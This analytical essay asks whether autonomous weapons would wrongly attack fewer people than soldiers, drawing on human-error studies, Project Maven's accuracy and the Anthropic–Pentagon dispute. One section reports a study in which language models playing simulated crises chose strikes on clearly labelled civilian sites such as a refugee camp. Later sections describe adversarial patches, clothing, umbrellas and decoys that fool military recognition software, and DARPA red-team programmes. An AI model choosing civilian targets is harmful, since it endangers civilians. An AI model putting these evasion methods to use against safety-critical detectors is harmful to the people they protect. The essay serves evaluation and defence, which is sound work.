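In one experiment, researchers showed American military cadets a series of faces, each followed by a brief glimpse of a man holding either a gun or a harmless object such as a drill. The cadets had to decide as fast as they could whether to shoot. They more often mistook a tool for a gun after seeing a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. In similar experiments with police officers, the race of the man on the screen changed how certain officers needed to be before they shot, but not how well they could tell armed suspects from unarmed ones. In terms of the earlier truck example, the stereotype lowered their threshold. A machine can apply one threshold to everybody,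 but it could learn prejudice if its developers trained it on pictures that prejudiced people had labelled.

Another set of experiments tested Patriot operators. Aircraft appeared on their screens one at a time and behaved partly like a friend and partly like an enemy. The operators made different decisions about the same information depending on its order, because they gave too much weight to whatever came first.

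A correctly designed program would not have this fault. If the pieces of evidence are independent, the odds that an aircraft is hostile are

odds after the evidence = odds beforehand × *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₙ

where each *r* is how many times likelier that piece of evidence is if the aircraft is hostile than if it is friendly. An uninformative clue, like the arches at Kunduz, has an *r* of 1. With even odds to begin with and three clues worth 4, ½ and ¼, the final odds are 1 to 2, or a one in three chance that the aircraft is hostile, whatever the order. This is one of the clearest advantages a machine could have. It disappears if the machine must fire before all the evidence arrives, however. After the first clue alone, the odds would be 4 to 1 in favour of an enemy, and the best program in the world would agree with the hasty operator.

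Experience didn't eliminate these habits. Researchers gave trained officers in a ship's air defence team six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each, with radar emissions, flight schedules, radio messages and changes of speed and height to consider. Like novices, the officers ignored how common different kinds of aircraft were, let the order of the evidence strongly influence them and remembered best whatever supported their conclusions.

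Heller's most alarming figure comes from Norway, where 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people whom nobody had positively identified as combatants. Heller gives no figure for rested cadets, so the result doesn't show how much of this willingness came from exhaustion and how much from obedience. This matters because a machine that never tires might still follow the same order every time.

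Other experiments do isolate the effects of strain. After 49 minutes of a demanding mental task, soldiers were 16 per cent more likely to shoot at a target they should have spared. In another experiment, police officers had to shoot armed suspects and spare those who were surrendering. When researchers made them anxious, the officers got almost 20 per cent of these decisions wrong, nearly twice as many as they otherwise did. Simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather and verbal abuse impaired the mental performance of Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than being drunk would have.

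These effects very likely run in the same direction in combat, where fear, noise and exhaustion are worse. Soldiers in Iraq told the Mental Health Advisory Team that they slept an average of 5.6 hours a night, and junior soldiers who were short of sleep were more likely to report an accident or mistake that had affected the mission. Officers who were short of sleep reported no more mistakes than rested officers, but the team thought this might be because they underestimated the effect of sleep loss.

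The experiments are much better at showing which conditions lead people to make more errors than at supplying a value for *x*. Experimenters decide how many of the people on the screen are armed, and participants who must answer at once can't take cover, call for advice or wait. A 20 per cent error rate in such a test doesn't mean that soldiers shoot one in five people who try to surrender. The rate in battle could be lower because soldiers can take more time over many decisions, or higher because somebody is trying to kill them.

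### When a mistake is a failure of procedure

Investigators tend to classify wrongful attacks as either honest errors or crimes. Better sensors might reduce the errors, and a machine's lack of anger might reduce the crimes. The misidentification statistics mainly cover errors and the 2006 survey covers misconduct, so combining them into one figure for human failure would be misleading.

Some attacks are hard to classify as either mistakes or crimes. The lawyer Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan examined the US military's own assessments of civilian casualties. In *“Mistakes” in War* (2024), they argue that the law may treat some "mistakes" as crimes, even though the people responsible often escape any consequences, and that it also requires states to prevent some mistakes. CNA takes the narrower view that only intentional acts and serious negligence are war crimes. They disagree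 partly about how much carelessness an investigator should excuse as the ordinary confusion of war.

An attack in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, in February 2010 shows how a procedure can fail even when people see what is there. According to CNA, American troops who expected an attack had a Predator drone follow two vehicles, later joined by a third, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the troops. Analysts watching the video reported seeing children, but they could reach the troops only through the drone's crew, whose descriptions were more aggressive, and the troops never learned about the children. Helicopters then attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested they were women.

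Lewis described the same attack more bluntly in PBS's *How negligence, systemic issues lead to civilian casualties from U.S. airstrikes*. The troops knew roughly in which direction the enemy lay, and their drone found "the nearest thing along that line". A better recognition program would have given the crew a second report of children, when they hadn't passed on the first. A program allowed to stop the attack might have saved everyone in the vehicles, but so might a radio link between the analysts and the troops.

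Armies can correct such failures. In May 2009, an attack at Bala Balouk killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. The international force in Afghanistan then changed how it planned operations. It studied what normal life looked like in an area before acting, and positioned snipers in advance so that troops would be less likely to need bombs or artillery. These changes left soldiers with fewer decisions to make under pressure. Civilian casualties caused by the force fell, and Lewis found no apparent harm to its missions or its own troops. Other changes in the war may have contributed to the fall, but it still suggests that a good part of *x* depends on procedures rather than human nature.

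Other armies also describe such attacks as errors. Hathaway, Khan and Revkin cite an Israeli strike in 2024 that the army called "a grave mistake" resulting from mistaken identification, and another that killed dozens of people in a camp in Rafah, which Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu called a tragic accident. They ask whether errors that recur predictably, and that nobody studies, are really mistakes. The answer affects what level of human error machines should be compared with. If an army could prevent half its errors by reading its own reports, a machine that halved them would only match what the army should have done already.

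### What it would take to measure *x*

Armies have been slow to collect the data. In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff called for checking the American method of estimating collateral damage against what actually happened. A follow-up study that Lewis co-wrote repeated the call in 2018 and found that the method "has never been calibrated with real world data", as quoted in Defense Daily. CNA recommends that states compare how often autonomous and other weapons attack the wrong people, but they can't do this until they know the rate for the other weapons.

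To build a usable baseline, an army would first record every serious decision about whether to attack, including decisions to hold fire. Each time, it would note what the people deciding could see, what intelligence they had, how long they had to decide and when they had last slept. Independent investigators would then visit a random sample of the places attacked. The sample would have to include attacks that the army believed had harmed nobody, because errors there would otherwise go unnoticed. Investigators would also record why each error happened, so that a state could tell whether its autonomous weapon addressed the cause.

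Deliberate killings would be the hardest to count. The killers have strong reasons to hide them, and in 2006 fewer than half the soldiers surveyed said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent person. Investigators would need to speak to witnesses on the other side.

The army could also run a machine's recognition software silently alongside its soldiers and record what it would have attacked. This would reveal cases in which the person was right and the machine wrong, which famous disasters leave out. People and software would judge the same scenes, though the test would not reproduce an enemy's efforts to fool a weapon in actual use.

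If soldiers wrongly attacked someone in 1 per cent of cases and a machine in 0.5 per cent, investigators would need to examine about 4,700 attacks by each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Heller's test applies to each kind of combat situation separately, so a state would need a sample of that size for city fighting, another for open country, and so on.

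## How well machines identify targets

The second premise of the "humans also err" argument is that an autonomous weapon can do the soldiers' job with fewer wrongful attacks. To do that, its software must first recognise what its sensors pick up. Recognition is easier to test than whether the weapon obeys the law, but most public evidence still consists of officials' remarks and journalists' accounts of military tests.

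### Soldiers against software

The best-known comparison involves Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise in which the software scanned satellite images, flagged a decommissioned tank as a possible target, prompted soldiers to confirm it, and then sent a message to a rocket launcher.

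Nordot, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven. It also reports that Maven's figure fell to 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* gives the same 84 and 60 per cent figures and says the people were analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Neither account says how the people did in snow, so it's unclear how much of Maven's drop came from a weakness in the software and how much from images that anyone would have found hard.

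These scores also leave out false alarms, which matter most to civilians. This omission can make reports confusing, as the early ones on Maven show. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* says that a week after combat trials began, the software identified people, vehicles and buildings with about 80 per cent accuracy. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. The two figures may come from different trials, but both could be true of the same one. In an invented example, a video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 80 of them along with 100 rocks and trees. It has found 80 per cent of the vehicles, but about 56 per cent of its detections are wrong.

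Kraus was reviewing *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson. Another review of the book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre searched. At that rate, in a hypothetical search of 100 square kilometres containing 50 tanks, software that found 60 per cent of the tanks would mark 30 tanks and 1,000 other things. An analyst can discard the 1,000, but an autonomous weapon might attack them. This comparison is a little unfair, because engineers who expect a person to check the results have good reason to set a low detection threshold. They could set a higher one for an autonomous weapon, which would then make fewer false detections but miss more tanks.

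Software sometimes spots people whom analysts miss or are slow to notice. *Point, click, destroy* describes a shepherd who wandered into the picture just before a planned American drone strike. The analyst took 40 seconds to notice him, but when the team later ran Maven on the same video, it found him in less than a second. During a raid in Somalia, Maven detected someone hiding in bushes whom no human screener had seen. These cases are good reasons to give soldiers the software, but they are weaker evidence for letting it decide whether to strike, because a detector that marks every moving thing would also have found the shepherd.

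Kraus quotes a Maven team member who told Manson, "The machine can't be worse than a human." The team member had witnessed a friendly-fire shooting in 2011 and believed an algorithm would never have taken the shot. He may be right about that shot, but the tank test shows that a machine can be much worse than a human. Manson told The Wire China that Maven's developers struggled to say which was better in general, partly because they had no baseline for people. They also thought the comparison unfair, since software can search far more ground than any analyst. Searching more ground helps find tanks, but it also creates more chances to mistake a tractor for a tank.

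### The same software in another country

Maven's success rate depended heavily on where the army used it. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 per cent rate in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent in Ukraine, where the software had trouble with snow and with tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Scores recovered after the Americans gathered new satellite images and had companies retrain the models, but that took time, and an army may need its weapons most in the first days of a war.

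These failures illustrate the brittleness Scharre warned about. Driverless-car companies can reduce the problem by filming more streets, but armies can't easily film enemy forces at war. Training one Maven algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images. When the Maven team wanted to build a submarine detector, it found that the hard drives on the US Navy's submarine-hunting aircraft were wiped after every mission. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* warns that pictures of Chinese exercises are not enough to train weapons for a large war, so developers will have to rely partly on artificial images.

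More testing can make brittleness worse. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. If they keep adjusting it until it does well there, it may get worse in the tropics. The war can also change. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives the example of an army that changes its uniforms, which makes software trained on the old ones less accurate at recognising its soldiers.

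Image recognition has improved since Bloomberg reported its figures, so 60 per cent is out of date, but nobody seems to have published a newer comparison of soldiers and Maven. The more recent evidence is about ships. The Maven team began collecting pictures of Chinese vessels in 2023, and later showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that its software could recognise a Chinese destroyer. But Manson said in 2026 that accuracy was still not as good as anyone would want. On a small boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt the tracking.

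There is much better public information about how widely the Pentagon uses Maven than about how accurately it identifies targets. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days of the 2026 war, in which American forces used Maven. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, while The New York Times and others reported the destruction of civilian facilities. A count of targets struck does not show how often the targets were correctly identified.

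### Ninety per cent confident, 25 per cent right

Software that fails in new conditions is less dangerous if it reports low confidence, because a weapon can then hold its fire. In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a test in which an experimental US Air Force program was right about 25 per cent of the time but estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program had learned to find a single surface-to-surface missile from a sensor looking at a slant, but the testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson blamed the training data.

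Recognition programs usually attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 90 per cent of the answers scored at 90 per cent are correct. Engineers can check this on test images, but the result holds only for images of a similar kind. A typical program divides its confidence among the categories it was trained on, so the score reflects how much better "missile" fits than "lorry" or "building". An unfamiliar picture can still get a high score if it fits one category much better than the others, and the program may have no way to detect that the picture is unlike any it was trained on.

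If a weapon attacks whenever its confidence reaches 90 per cent, and that confidence is well calibrated, at most about one attack in ten will be a mistake. If conditions change as they did in the Air Force test, about three in four attacks will be mistakes, with no drop in confidence to warn anyone. A stricter threshold might not help much, because the wrong answers also have high confidence scores.

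This was one experimental program, and the testers changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it isn't clear which caused the failure. Newer programs may be better calibrated. People are often overconfident too, as the crew of the USS Vincennes were about the airliner. But a soldier can notice that a view is unfamiliar and ask someone else. Separate software could provide a similar check by comparing each new image with the training images and blocking an attack if they differ too much. This software would also need testing in conditions its designers had not chosen.

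### Hitting a target and choosing one

The war in Ukraine has produced many drones like the one Heller cites. An operator picks the target, and the drone guides itself there in the last stage of flight, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Its hit rate measures precision, while distinction depends on whether the operator chose the target correctly.

In an example with invented figures, operators pick 100 vehicles, of which 95 are military and 5 civilian. The drone is equally good at hitting both kinds.

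| Drone | Military vehicles hit | Civilian vehicles hit | Civilian share of hits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered by radio, hits 20% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| Guides itself at the end, hits 80% | 76 | 4 | 5% |

The second drone hits four times as often, but the share of its victims who are civilians stays the same. It can still save lives, because the army needs only a quarter as many flights to destroy the same number of military vehicles, and fewer drones crash into something beside the target. A high hit rate is therefore good evidence for this kind of guidance, but it isn't evidence that software could choose targets in the operator's place.

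Some drones in Ukraine may choose their own targets. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the Russian Lancet, a loitering munition, reportedly has AI-based autonomous targeting, and they list the Ukrainian Saker Scout among AI-enabled systems already in use. The list does not include how often these weapons picked the right target. Air Force Times quotes Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, who said autonomous targeting is effective in "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Since he sells weapons, his admission of a limit is more convincing than his claim that they work. The limit is also plausible, because nearly every vehicle in view during a large armoured attack is military, so even a crude recogniser would rarely hit a civilian one. An army could learn little from those results about how the recogniser would perform on a road with both military and civilian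 traffic.

American attempts have gone less well. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the drones she investigated. This was partly because the software was late, offices competed with each other, and the programs were hard to fit to different drones, not purely because recognition failed. *Point, click, destroy* describes two of the weapons, an aerial drone called Goalkeeper and an explosive jet ski called Whiplash, as able to find and attack targets on their own, but Manson said in March 2026 that they "aren't quite there". The Belfer Center's report, which covers events up to December 2024, judged that fully autonomous weapons suitable for defending Taiwan were at least five years away. AI has advanced quickly since then, so that estimate may be too long.

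A correct detection doesn't make a target lawful. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* summarises an investigation by The Intercept and the monitoring group Airwars. During the American raid on the leader of Islamic State in 2019, Maven detected a vehicle carrying a farm labourer and two friends. A ground commander called in an attack that killed the friends, and the labourer lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If the three were civilians, as the investigation found, the fatal error was about who was in the vehicle, which Maven had correctly detected.

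The bombing of a primary school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 killed more than 170 people, most of them pupils. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, the American military had missed a note saying the target was a school, and ageing databases were a large part of the problem. Some targeting experts hope software could check targets against public maps and flag anything odd for a person to review. Comparing records in this way could save many lives, but a better camera on the weapon might have made no difference in Minab.

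*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), the article from that investigation, finds no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Airwars data show that American strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia both rose after Maven arrived there. Bureau of AI notes that policy changes contributed to the rise. The rise is therefore evidence against the assumption that better detection automatically reduces civilian deaths, though it doesn't show that Maven caused any.

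### Language models that choose targets

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can propose whole plans of attack. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) tested three of them in 90 simulated crises, 30 per model. In each, six copies of the same model played six unnamed countries for 14 turns. Each turn, a country could take up to three actions from a list of 30. Half of the listed actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

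| Model | Civilian strikes per run (95% confidence interval) | Runs with at least one | Dual-use strikes per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 (Meta) | 3.47 (2.03 to 4.91) | about two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 1.50 (0.41 to 2.59) | about one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 (Google) | 0.90 (0.11 to 1.69) | about one-sixth | 14.77 |

The intervals are wide, and for civilian strikes per run, only the difference between LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 was statistically significant. Dual-use strikes can be lawful, depending on how the enemy uses the site. Drinkall gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on past attacks. The average for the strikes the models chose rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

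If every country used all its actions, a run contained 252 choices. Picking at random would have produced 42 civilian strikes, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. But the list clearly labeled each target, so a model that chose the refugee camp had not mistaken it for a barracks. These were deliberate attacks on civilians, which Arkin hoped machines would avoid because they feel no anger or desire for revenge. The study suggests that removing those emotions isn't enough. Software can choose an unlawful target because of how its developers trained it or how its users described the situation.

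The figures are a poor guide to what a real weapon would do. Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged aggression, and that the study has no human baseline. People playing the same game might also have bombed the camp. OpenAI, Google and Meta have since released newer models, which could do better or worse, and armed forces might adapt a model before using it. The result is a good reason to test each model separately and over many turns, since a single question at the start would have missed the later escalation.

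### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, the reliability of language models became part of a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. American forces were using Claude alongside Maven in the war with Iran. Manson told Bateman that the language models sped up the decisions made after targets were found in images, but did not find the targets themselves.

In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson says that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The company argued that language models were not ready for use in such weapons and needed more testing. According to Manson, the Pentagon replied that it does not carry out mass domestic surveillance and already has a policy on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use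 of force". The negotiations were partly about the word "appropriate", which Manson considers vague and compatible with mere supervision. The government labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was challenging this in court in April 2026.

The dispute was also political. President Trump called Anthropic "left-wing nut jobs", and Manson finds it hard to separate the political quarrel from the one about technology. Anthropic was willing to do some work on autonomy and entered a Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, but it was not selected. Kraus notes that other companies, including Google, were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms.

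Test results could answer an objection based on reliability, but not the view that a machine must never decide to kill. However, nothing in Manson's account suggests that either side offered an error rate. The failures of Maven and the Air Force program give some support to Anthropic's caution, but those were image-recognition programs, and Drinkall did not test Claude. The Pentagon's policy concerns how much judgement people should exercise, so a weapon's accuracy does not determine whether a commander complies with it.

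### From radars to wounded soldiers

Machines are best at identifying radars, because a weapon can compare the frequency and pattern of a radar's signal with a stored list, in snow or jungle alike. The Harpy has attacked radars this way since the late 1980s, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe it as predictable. A radar of a listed military type will also still be a military target when the weapon arrives.

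Warships are harder to identify, but they are large, usually stand out against the water and differ in shape from most civilian vessels. Manson reports an argument that a military could accept more errors at sea than in a city, because a missed shot hits water. In a war, officers might declare a section of sea hostile, give commercial ships time to leave and let weapons attack whatever remained, even if the software couldn't tell one ship from another. That might work, but civilians would then depend on the warning for protection instead of the software, and a fishing crew that never heard it would be in great danger.

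Machines are also well suited to identifying aircraft in some respects, because radar can measure speed, height and course precisely, and few objects in the sky resemble a fighter jet. It is harder to tell whose aircraft it is. In 2003, the Patriot's computer classified the British Tornado as a missile despite having good measurements of it.

Whether a person is a lawful target often depends on facts that a single image may not show, such as whether a soldier is surrendering, whether one lying still is wounded or taking aim, or whether the box a civilian is carrying to the front line holds ammunition or bread. To judge this, software would have to follow what people do over time and understand the setting. It would also need thousands of labelled examples, but hardly anyone films these situations, and lawyers would disagree about some of the labels. Maven had trouble in Ukraine even with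 tanks that had lost their turrets, which are easier to identify correctly because the damage is visible and the tanks don't move.

Newer AI can describe a scene in far more detail than the early Maven models could, so it may soon be able to do these tasks. But no public test seems to have compared the mistakes of trained soldiers and current software on the same realistic scenes of surrender, injury and civilians near fighting. There is also no public record of how many civilians a weapon in use has attacked for each lawful target it chose by itself. An army could run such a comparison of soldiers and software on a training ground, using actors and cameras. The test should include smoke, snow and places the developers had never seen, and give the soldiers as long to decide as they would have in battle.

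## How far enemy countermeasures change the comparison

Researchers have often fooled recognition software in the laboratory, but they have much weaker evidence about how easily an enemy could do it in war, and even less about whether the same tricks would fool soldiers. Most of their experiments test ways to hide real targets from a weapon. Tricks that make a weapon attack the wrong target matter more to an argument about wrongful killing, but the main field tests leave them out.

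### Eight Marines and a robot

Scharre's 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds* recounts a trial by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of US Marines spent six days walking around in front of a robot so that its software could learn to recognise people. On the seventh day, DARPA challenged them to touch the robot undetected. Eight Marines tried, and the software detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

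The Marines needed no computer and no access to the software's code. But they had spent most of a week with the machine, which is more than most enemies would get. The software had also been trained on little except people walking. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced a long way since.

The published account mentions no human guard, so the trial doesn't show that one would have done better. A guard probably would have caught the pair under the box, because Phil Root of DARPA could hear them giggling the whole time, but the test would have been fairer if they had been quieter.

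The robot's error was also the kind less dangerous to civilians. A weapon with this software would not have fired at any of the eight Marines. It would have been useless at the soldiers' job of standing guard, but it wouldn't have killed anyone wrongfully.

### Patterns that hide cars and people

Other researchers design adversarial inputs, usually printed patterns that confuse a recognition program. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tried to hide cars from an overhead camera. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, designed clothing to hide people from drones. Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, attacked drones that follow a person at a fixed distance. They used a patterned umbrella that makes the person seem further away, so the drone flies closer. In all three studies, the software used images from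 a single camera.

| Study | What the researchers knew about the software | Distance and view | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | Everything | From above, at about 40 and 60 metres | Software's confidence fell to between 20 and 75% of normal |
| Yan and colleagues, digital tests | Everything about one program, which they used to design the pattern | Simulated drone views, mostly from the side | Known program missed the person 93% of the time, and seven others 40 to 96% |
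| Xie and colleagues, ground tests | Everything | Starting 6 to 12 metres away | An improved pattern brought the drone within half a metre in every trial, against both programs tested |

These results are impressive, but each depends on conditions that an enemy might not have. Woo and Lee attacked an old program and used only three cars. Their table of outdoor results cites a 2022 study, so the measurements may be older than the paper. Lower confidence also doesn't always hide a car. If a weapon attacks at a score of 0.5 or higher and normally gives a car 0.9, a fall to a quarter of the normal score would hide the car, but a fall to three-quarters would leave it at about 0.68, and the weapon would still attack.

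Woo and Lee found that digital tests could favour the wrong method. Patterns placed around the car reduced the software's confidence most on a computer, but patterns on the roof generally worked better outdoors, probably because they moved with the car and stayed in view.

Their digital tests also included a random pattern. A standard detection score fell from 56 to 20 per cent with the random pattern on the car's roof, and to 6 per cent with the pattern designed to fool the software. The random pattern therefore produced nearly three-quarters of the drop that the designed one did. The designed pattern cut the software's confidence much more, by 73 per cent against 29 per cent for the random one. Even so, some of the effect of what looks like a sophisticated attack may come from covering part of the car.

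Camouflage patterns can also give away the vehicles they are supposed to hide. *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022) found that software could detect most of the patterns tested, including some it had not seen in training, more easily than it could detect vehicles.

An attack that works on one program may have little effect on another. When Yan and colleagues designed their clothing against a different program, the other seven missed the person between 14 and 79 per cent of the time. They also tested four earlier methods the same way, and these hid the person from the main program in only 3 to 43 per cent of cases. The new method may do as badly in someone else's test. The researchers report that the pattern kept working when they filmed from a drone outdoors, but they filmed only one person in one set of printed clothes.

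Xie and colleagues carried their test drone by hand for safety, so those trials only approximated flight. They report that every trial brought the drone within 9 metres, close enough to catch it with a net gun, but some trials started closer than that. The improved patterns scored 54 per cent on a digital measure of success against the programs they were designed for, but only 4 per cent against others. Still, the team fooled three commercial drones without knowing how their software worked, and some demonstrations ended in a capture or a crash.

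The same study tested a defensive program that raises an alarm when the tracked object stops moving like a pedestrian. It caught about 61 per cent of the original attacks, but only 3 per cent after the researchers redesigned the attacks to evade it.

### RAND's reasons for doubt

RAND, an American research organisation, studied whether an enemy could use such patterns in a real military operation. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022) concluded that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to American forces than academic research implies. The RAND team also failed to reproduce some published attacks, and suspected that other researchers had picked their best examples.

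For their field test, they drove a Jeep through scrub and desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). They had complete knowledge of the three recognition programs, the best case for an attacker. In digital tests, their patterns cut detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep, the patterns interfered with recognition at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer resolve them.

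A surveillance aircraft may be many kilometres away, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that at that distance a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field, which is too large for anything that moves. An enemy also can't control the aircraft's height or viewing angle. The aircraft's software can examine each picture at several scales, and a pattern that works at one scale will probably fail at another.

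The field test also has weaknesses, since two of the programs had learned from pictures of towns, and one often mistook the Jeep for a building even without a pattern. Woo and Lee's patterns still had an effect at 60 metres. The two results are compatible because the effect depends on how much detail the camera captures, which varies with the lens and the size of the pattern as well as the distance. RAND's argument is therefore strong for aircraft that watch from far away, but weaker for a small attack drone that identifies its target from 20 metres.

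Zhang and colleagues add that hiding from video is harder than hiding from a photograph. Even if a pattern worked on 99 per cent of frames, software processing 30 frames a second would identify the vehicle correctly about once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that errors are independent between frames, which is doubtful. Neighbouring frames look almost the same, so a pattern that fools the software in one will probably fool it in the next.

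The same arithmetic also implies a risk to civilians. If a decoy fooled the software in 1 per cent of frames, a weapon that needed only one matching frame to fire would attack the decoy within a few seconds on average. Requiring the same identification over many frames would make the weapon much harder to trick into firing, but also easier to hide from.

Keeping the software secret gives only limited protection. In a digital experiment with a simple program that was right 73 per cent of the time, attackers who knew everything about it cut its accuracy to 8 per cent. Attackers who knew neither its design nor its training data still cut it to 18 per cent. However, the attackers could alter every part of the picture, which nobody can do to a real landscape.

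RAND's study applies only partly to autonomous weapons because it covered hiding but not decoys, and because its hypothetical operation had a person check every target the software found. Without that check, a false detection can become a wrongful attack.

Within those limits, RAND's finding helps the defenders of autonomous weapons. Patterns designed to fool software are the clearest example of a trick that works on machines but not on people. If they are impractical in war, an enemy must rely more on nets, sheds and dummies, which fool people too. RAND says these methods are often cheaper and more effective than the patterns. But the Marines' box and fir tree show that ordinary tricks can work much better on a machine than they probably would on a person.

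### More than one sensor

Zhang and colleagues expected several different sensors to defeat most attacks, because a printed pattern that fools a camera doesn't fool radar or a radio receiver. They also tested radar separately in a simulation, where small metal reflectors on vehicles cut the software's score for finding and correctly naming the vehicles from 57 to 32 per cent. Retraining the software on such scenes brought the score back to 56 per cent. The reflectors also appeared as bright spots, which would invite a closer look.

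RAND's report said that attacks were then limited to one type of sensor, but that is no longer a safe assumption. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on software that combines visible and infrared pictures, and cites earlier work on a single patch meant to fool both kinds of camera in the physical world. Visible and infrared cameras are fairly similar, though, and fooling a camera, a radar and a radio receiver together would be much harder.

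RAND's example of combining sensors badly is a self-driving Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Although nobody was trying to deceive the car, two of the three failed to identify the woman correctly as she wheeled her bicycle across the road, so a majority vote would have failed as well. In the last 5.6 seconds before the crash, the software reclassified her at least six times, each time discarding its record of where she had been.

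### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA has run two programmes on these problems, starting with Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) in 2019. Defences at the time worked only against particular attacks, and GARD aimed to find some that would resist whole categories. DARPA's *GARD* lists the results, including a platform for testing defences, a software toolbox and a set of pictures for studying printed patterns. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA passed defensive tools from the programme to the Pentagon's AI office that year. These tools make it easier to measure how well a defence works, but DARPA's summary gives no error rate for a defended weapon.

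The second programme, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), is meant to test whether the laboratory attacks matter in practice. DARPA's *SABER* says nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings and the risks to AI on the battlefield remain "largely unknown". DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month series of exercises in which a red team, a group that plays the enemy, attacks working military systems. According to SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, the team will spend nine months on ground vehicles and then repeat the exercises with drones.

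The plan corrects some of the faults of earlier tests. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the red team should consider several sensors, such as a drone's colour and thermal cameras, and will receive different amounts of information about the systems. The programme manager, Nathaniel Bastian, also wants the team to examine the surroundings, the sensors and the data links as well as the recognition software. An enemy would have no reason to limit its attacks to the software that interests academics.

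BAE Systems received a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). DARPA does not seem to have published any results by early December, so for now SABER is better evidence of how little the Pentagon knows about its machines' vulnerability than of how vulnerable they are.

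The evidence from the war in Ukraine includes few numbers. The weapon maker Matviyuk's caveat about camouflage and Maven's trouble with turretless tanks both suggest that a change of appearance can matter a great deal, but neither comes with a rate at which camouflage or decoys defeated self-guiding weapons.

Jamming in Ukraine has sometimes favoured autonomous guidance over human control, because drones that guide themselves at the end of their flight can cope with losing the radio link. Not all countermeasures therefore count against autonomy. But the more an army relies on software to get past jamming, the more its enemy gains from disguising vehicles instead.

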